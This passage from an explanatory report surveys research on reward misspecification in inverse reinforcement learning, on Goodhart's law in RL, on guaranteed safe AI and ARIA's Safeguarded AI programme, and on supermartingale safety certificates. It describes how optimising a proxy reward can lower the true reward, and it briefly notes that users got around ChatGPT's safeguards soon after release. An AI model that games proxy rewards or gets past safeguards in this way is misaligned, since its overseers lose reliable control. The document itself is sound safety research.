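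The measure is useful because it bounds regret, the true reward lost by following the wrong objective. If someone replaces one policy with another that scores at least as high under the learned reward, the loss is at most a constant times the distance times the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. A matching lower bound means that when the distance is large, some such replacement loses a lot of true reward. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

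Two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD, lack these bounds. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions, a STARC measure correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. STARC distances are harder to estimate in continuous environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance was 0, but they estimated it at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates still put the test rewards in the right order.

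### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses this distance to revisit the open question and shows that the reassurance was wrong. If the discount factor is even slightly wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee that the learned reward is within any given distance below 0.5 of the true one.

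The two-state example shows why. Suppose the demonstrator discounts at 0.9 and the algorithm assumes 0.91. The demonstrator behaves identically whether the true reward is the original column of the table or the column with Φ(B) = 200. But at 0.91, moving to B and staying there is worth about +11 under the original reward and −11 under the other, while staying in A is worth 0 under both. The two rewards then rank all policies in opposite orders, so they are at distance 1. The algorithm receives the same behaviour either way, so it returns the same answer, which must be at least 0.5 away from one of the two rewards. A smaller error in the discount only requires a larger Φ(B).

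Wrong dynamics cause the same problem. In Skalse and Abate's example of a slippery grid, an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for all three moves, and another might give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery grid, so behaviour there can't distinguish them, but on a grid that isn't slippery they reward opposite directions.

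A further theorem concerns small errors in the observed policy, such as errors from estimating it with finitely many samples. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 picks an action about 50.02% of the time if it is better than the alternative by 0.001, and about 49.98% of the time if it is worse by the same amount. Telling these opposite preferences apart would take millions of observations. Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't solve this, because shaping can make a reward numerically large without affecting behaviour. The theorem covers every model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, including both noisy models above.

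These are worst-case results, and the cases are unusual. The discount example used rewards of up to 200 to disguise a preference worth 1 per step, and few people are likely to have such a reward function. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of candidate rewards might avoid the problem, provided that the true reward stays in the set. Their synthesis of this research, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors that shrank as the models improved. IRL may therefore often work tolerably well, but proving that it recovered the right objective requires assumptions well beyond the standard ones.

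### The geometry of Goodhart's law

If the true objective is unavailable, the learner must optimise a proxy reward instead. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of when this happens in an MDP.

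Jacek Karwowski, Oliver Hayman, Xingjian Bai, Klaus Kiendlhofer, Charlie Griffin and Skalse, all but Kiendlhofer at Oxford, wrote *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. According to their forum post of the same title, they wrote it in a programme called OxAI Safety Labs, with Skalse as mentor. Abate is not an author, but the paper is connected to OXCAV through Skalse and through its mathematics, since it measures the gap between two rewards by an angle that belongs to the STARC family.

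The explanation uses a policy's occupancy measure, which lists, for each state and action, how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps discounted. In the two-state example, the policy that moves from A to B and stays there has an occupancy of 1 for moving from A, 9 for staying in B and 0 for everything else. Multiplying each occupancy by its original reward and adding the results gives the total of 10.

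This works for every policy and every reward, so total reward is a linear function of the occupancy measure. The set of all possible occupancy measures is a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon but usually with many more dimensions. Its corners come from policies that never randomise. Training then amounts to moving through this shape towards higher total reward.

The polygon with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0, 1.5) shows the effect in two dimensions. The true reward is (1, 0), so only the horizontal coordinate matters, and the proxy is (0.6, 0.8), at an angle of 53° to it. Steepest ascent on the proxy starts at the origin and moves in the direction (0.6, 0.8) until it hits the sloping edge at about (0.64, 0.86). By then the true reward has risen from 0 to 0.64. Because the path must stay within the polygon, it then follows the edge up and to the left, where the proxy still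 increases, and ends at (0, 1.5). Along the edge, the proxy rises from 1.07 to 1.2 and the true reward falls back to 0.

With a proxy of (0.8, 0.6), at 37° to the true reward, the walk would turn the other way at the edge and reach the maximum true reward of 1. The critical angle in this polygon is 45°. In general, each new boundary forces a turn, which may start a decline in true reward. Karwowski and colleagues show that the proxy rises more and more slowly per unit of distance, so declines become more likely as optimisation continues.

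### How often it happens, and when to stop

To see how common the effect is, they generated MDPs of four kinds: grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, grids with a cliff, random MDPs with up to 512 states, and trees. For each MDP they drew two random rewards, took one as the true reward and blended it with the other in varying proportions to get ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy at increasing strengths and recorded the true reward. Of 30,400 data points, 19.3% had a drop, meaning the true reward ended below its earlier peak.

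The 19.3% figure depends heavily on this procedure. Because the figure counts drops of any size, and real designers don't create proxies by mixing in random numbers, it is a poor estimate of how often a hand-written or learned reward would fail. The result does establish that the effect doesn't require a contrived environment.

The geometry also yields a stopping rule. Suppose the true reward is at an angle of at most θ to the proxy. Training should stop as soon as

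(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × (length of the proxy reward),

where the distance is between occupancy measures and the length counts only the part of the reward that affects how policies compare. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round, but its Corollary 1 is correct.) Past this point, at least one candidate for the true reward would start to fall. In the polygon with the 53° proxy, the ratio is 1 on the way to the edge and 0.14 along it, and the threshold is 0.8, so the rule stops at the edge and keeps the 0.64.

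In the experiments, early stopping prevented every drop in the true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. With the 37° proxy, for example, the ratio along the edge is again 0.14 and the threshold is 0.6, so the rule stops at a true reward of 0.86, although continuing would have reached 1. The rule stops when any candidate within the angle might be about to fall, and most of the time that candidate isn't the true reward.

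The stopping rule requires occupancy measures and θ in advance. The occupancy measures can be calculated from the transition probabilities or, less accurately, estimated from many sampled runs. If the assumed θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule, and if it is too large, training stops earlier than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the reward-learning process or from expert judgements of the true reward, and refer to the STARC paper for how to do this in large environments. But that paper's robot-arm estimate of the distance between two equivalent rewards was off by 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of about 53° and would stop training far too soon.

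### Responses

The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024. Most of the recorded debate is in the comments on the forum post. The fullest copy of the post is *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* on the mirror site GreaterWrong.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected there that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, whereas the paper treats it as a matter of approximation. When British officials paid for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes. The number of dead snakes had been a reasonable proxy until then, but afterwards it was not even roughly right. A bound on the angle between proxy and true reward seems to assume that this doesn't happen.

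One author replied that the angle doesn't depend on which states people normally visit. A proxy that matches the true reward only in familiar situations is therefore at a large angle to it, and the theorem still applies. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't solve the practical problem, because to choose θ the officials would have had to know how badly their reward would perform once snake farms existed. The same author conceded that the results are mainly useful for training schemes that keep re-estimating the distance as the policy changes.

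Another commenter suspected that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. In a Mario game where the proxy rewards moving right, early training also makes Mario more likely to fall into the first pit, so a "reward for falling into pits" rises along with the proxy at first. To protect against that reward, training would have to end before Mario learns to jump. A respondent said that a bound on the angle excludes such opposed rewards, but called finding the bound "a pretty big question" and wasn't satisfied with any existing method.

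A third commenter, who had proved theorems about power-seeking in MDPs, liked the geometric view and thought the field had neglected it, but doubted that it applies to language models, whose training probably looks nothing like steepest ascent through a polytope. Language models do show the same rise and fall, however, in experiments that Karwowski and colleagues cite. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised language models against a learned reward, and the true score eventually declined after improving at first. The decline was less steep when the reward model was larger or had more training data. That fits the geometric account, in which a closer proxy causes less trouble, but it would also fit many other explanations.

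## The guaranteed safe AI paper and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

A correct proof can fail to make a system safe for reasons other than a wrong reward. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) tries to set out everything that a safety guarantee for an AI system would need. Abate is one of its 17 authors. The paper grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where four of the others (David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark) realised how similar their research plans were.

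Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in an AI system, because testers can miss serious failures. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had been evaluated for months. The paper draws a comparison with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. But engineers can model a bridge and its loads well, and nobody has a comparable model for many uses of AI.

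### The three components

In the paper's definition, a guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI against the specification, on the assumption that the world model is right.

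Some of OXCAV's tools already have this structure. DARSY, for example, uses an interval MDP as its world model and an LTL formula as its specification, and its verifier computes the worst-case probability of satisfying the formula. The paper's formal version is more general. Its world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI observes. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model. The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in a permitted range, such as at least 0.75.

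Using a set of distributions is most helpful for modelling people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. Suppose a pedestrian near a driverless car might stop, keep walking or turn back. The model can include all three possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must show that the car is safe in every case. But a long list of possibilities may leave the car with few permitted actions.

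The definition also sets three conditions:

- The specification must encode levels of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model.
- The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much.

The third condition is the hardest to meet outside a controlled setting. A household robot's world model would have to include everything the robot could damage, even things nobody mentioned, such as a glass door.

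### From proofs to estimates

The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, an upper bound on the probability that it does, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing time grows. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, which the table summarizes.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing quantitative |
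| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised to standardised and partly randomised |
| 4–5 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | A proven upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

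*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* treats level 8 as the minimum for a strong guarantee, but its definition also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit, as at levels 6 and 7. "Guaranteed" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because an estimate that is certain to converge eventually can still be badly wrong when someone has to rely on it.

OXCAV's exact certificates belong at level 9. Its PAC methods come close, but their bounds hold only with a stated confidence.

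The other two components have similar scales. World models range from no model, through black-box simulators and models that human experts have audited, to models proven consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to a complete description of what people want.

The paper's eight example applications differ greatly in difficulty. For translating a program into another language, the specification is that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain security flaws. The world model covers the program's permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. For medical diagnosis, the world model covers the human body and the environmental causes of disease. Researchers have already solved simple cases of program translation, while diagnosis would require expressing much of medicine mathematically.

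### Abate's role in the paper

Abate is eleventh in the author list and one of nine contributing authors. Dalrymple and Skalse share first authorship and correspondence, and they led the drafting. Six others are listed as core authors. The paper doesn't attribute passages to individual authors, so no particular argument can be credited to Abate. Skalse, who gave Oxford as his affiliation, connects the group to the paper more strongly than Abate does.

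The paper cites nine works that Abate co-wrote. Five concern reward functions, and Dalrymple and colleagues use them mainly to show that rewards cannot express some requirements and are hard to infer from behaviour. The paper cites the other four, on subjects such as neural certificates and reinforcement learning from logical formulas, as examples of ways to obtain guarantees. It cites none of the group's papers on finite models, although the tools in those papers match its three-part structure most closely.

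### Two projects for ARIA

Abate has a more direct role in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, which all work to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proof certificates.

Abate leads one of these, SAINT ("Safe AI ageNTs"), with Virginie Debauche and Niko Vertovec, who worked on the linear-bound method for checking neural certificates. The team mainly wants to develop certificates that can express more than a yes-or-no answer or a few particular kinds of probability, that cover more than one model of the agent or its environment, and that don't depend on a single fixed specification. For a delivery drone, this could mean a certificate that stays valid across a range of payloads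 and after a change in the no-fly zones. The team plans to combine exact solvers with statistical methods such as PAC guarantees.

Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham leads the second project, on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, and his team includes Diptarko Roy and Abate. ARIA's *Funded projects* showed both projects as active in September 2026. By then, ARIA had marked Nobuko Yoshida's separate Oxford project on communication protocols as closed. ARIA's project listings give no publications for SAINT.

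### How a supermartingale limits risk

A supermartingale certificate for safety assigns each state a nonnegative number V that is at least 1 in every unsafe state. From any safe state, the expected value of V after the next step must not exceed its current value. If V starts at 0.02, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 2%.

To see why, we can imagine freezing the system the moment it becomes unsafe. The expected value of V never rises, so it is at most 0.02 at any later time. V is at least 1 in every run that has become unsafe and at least 0 in all the others, so its expected value is at least the probability that the system has become unsafe. That probability therefore can't exceed 0.02.

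For example, take a gambler who wins one coin with probability 0.51 and loses one with probability 0.49 on each bet, and who stops only when broke. With x coins left, let V = (49/51)^x. Its expected value after the next bet is

0.51 × (49/51)^(x+1) + 0.49 × (49/51)^(x−1) = (49/51)^x,

so V neither rises nor falls on average. V is 1 when the gambler is broke and about 0.02 at 98 coins. A gambler who starts with 98 coins therefore has at most a 2% chance of ever going broke, even with no limit on the number of bets.

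### From safety to temporal specifications

This argument covers only staying out of unsafe states. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) extended the approach to omega-regular specifications, a class that includes all of LTL and is somewhat larger. The method first combines the system with an automaton that tracks progress, as in the group's work on reinforcement learning. Every such specification then becomes one or more conditions of the form "either A happens only finitely often, or B happens infinitely often". For example, if A is "a request is waiting" and B is "the server answers", the server must not stop answering for good while requests keep waiting.

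The certificate for such a condition is again a function V that is never negative. On average, V must fall by at least a fixed amount whenever the system is in A but not in B, may rise by a limited amount in B, and must not rise anywhere else. Since V can't fall below zero, a run that keeps returning to A must, with probability 1, also keep returning to B.

In one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a process starting at 0 counts up through the positive integers or down through the odd negative ones. The process must either visit even numbers infinitely often or eventually stay negative. The function that equals 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones proves that it does, because the function falls at each positive odd number, rises only at even numbers and stays constant on the negative branch.

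A certificate of this kind can only prove that a specification holds with probability 1, so it can't verify the many systems that sometimes fail in a random environment. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) removed this restriction by combining two certificates. One bounds the probability that the system ever leaves some region, and the other shows that runs which stay in the region satisfy the specification with probability 1. For example, if the risk of leaving is at most 2%, the specification holds with probability at least 98%.

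In the gambler example, the proven lower bound can be very close to the true probability of eventually going broke, which is about 0.670 for a gambler who starts with 10 coins. The proof uses the region of fortunes below a chosen cap. A gambler can't stay between zero and the cap forever, so anyone who never reaches the cap must go broke. The proven lower bound is 0.62 with a cap of 50 coins and 0.6702 with a cap of 200.

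Those certificates were worked out by hand. An automatic search proved a lower bound of only 0.38 with polynomials of degree 2, in about 9 seconds, and 0.62 with degree 5, in 88 seconds. The other test systems were similarly small, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the method would work on aircraft or power grids.

A month later, *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presented a different certificate for the same class of specifications, using the type of automaton from the group's reinforcement-learning work. Both teams described their certificate as the first with probability bounds for the whole class.

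A system could still satisfy its specification without having a certificate of the required form. A proof rule is complete if this can't happen. In May 2026, Abate, Ichtchenko and their co-authors gave the first complete rules of this kind for omega-regular specifications on systems with countably many states. If the specification holds with probability 1, a certificate exists. If it holds with a lower probability, there are certificates for probabilities as close to that value as desired.

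Their method breaks the specification into simpler questions about whether the system eventually reaches certain regions. One example is a gambler who borrows from the casino. The bets are fair while the gambler is solvent, but once in debt the gambler wins only 49% of the time. Fair betting eventually leads to debt with probability 1. From any debt, the chance of becoming solvent again is at most 49/51, so each fall into debt has at least a 2/51 chance (about 4%) of being permanent. The probability of recovering infinitely many times is therefore zero, so with probability 1 the gambler ends up in debt forever.

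The restriction to countably many states matters for control engineering because temperatures and positions are continuous. The decomposition also works for continuous states, but the final result requires a complete rule for "eventually reaches", which the paper takes from earlier work on countable systems. Completeness shows only that a certificate exists, and a computer may still be unable to find it.

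The 2025 and 2026 papers by Abate and his co-authors both acknowledge partial funding from the Safeguarded AI programme. Neither names a project, but both are clearly on the same subject as Giacobbe's project.

### ARIA changes course

The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries behind a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system's output be used only if it came with a mathematical guarantee. It had set aside £18 million for teams to develop specialised AI to do this. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled the competition for this money shortly before applications closed. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. He had already expected to select no winner.

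The programme also widened its scope from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. He said the new focus made sense because information technology offers faster feedback and because people will need better tools to oversee AI systems that carry out long research tasks.

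Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, was programme director by May 2026. In that month's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she confirmed that the £18 million had gone to the mathematical tools instead. She added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. As a precedent, she cited HACMS, an American defence programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

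The programme still plans to work on physical control later, "as the underlying tooling and capabilities mature", but it ends in 2027, which leaves little time. For Abate's group, the programme's support is more certain for theory than for applications. The thesis describes neural certificates as a promising way to verify neural controllers, and its reading list includes a paper on them by Abate, Giacobbe and others. The theory projects also kept their place in the programme. But the application funding open in September 2026 was for cybersecurity, so a demonstration on a real power grid or vehicle within the programme is less likely than under the original plan.

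### When the model or the specification is wrong

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. A proof that is correct for the model would then be misleading about reality. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. This works only for uncertainty the modeller has thought of. For example, an interval MDP with wide intervals allows for poor data about the wind, but not for a bird the model leaves out.

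Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because the AI's knowledge might be spread through a neural network in a form nobody can audit, and an AI can do serious harm without planning reliably.

The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and the best of the three. It is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make the resulting number reliable.

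A simple calculation shows how much the model matters. Suppose a supermartingale proves a risk of at most 2%, but there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong in a way that invalidates the proof. In the worst case, a wrong model means certain harm, so the total risk can be as high as

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069,

or about 7%. Even a perfect proof, with a risk of zero inside the model, would only reduce this to 5%. Beyond a certain point, then, effort is better spent on the model than on the proof. The 5% is itself a judgement, and the verifier can't supply it.

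Confidence in the model can fall over long horizons, even though the supermartingale bound doesn't weaken with time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a specification proven within the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error probability of 0.1% per step, this lower bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps.

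The paper therefore recommends monitoring the system during use and switching to a trusted backup controller when observations contradict the model. It also suggests approving a system only for a limited period, then verifying it again. Both measures help if the error appears in the observations before it causes harm.

The move to cybersecurity avoids part of the problem, since a program's behaviour is much easier to model than a patient's body. But attackers have compromised formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

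Specifications raise the same difficulty. The paper's appendix defines an event as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some normal level and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Someone still has to decide what counts as normal and how good each outcome is. Dalrymple and colleagues write that applying this definition in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge". They reply that other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective, and that AI can help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results.

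The problem is more manageable for narrow tasks. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will not make any pathogen on a fixed list requires no general definition of harm, though the proof does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the work of proving. The programme is funding tools to help people check these specifications and assumptions.
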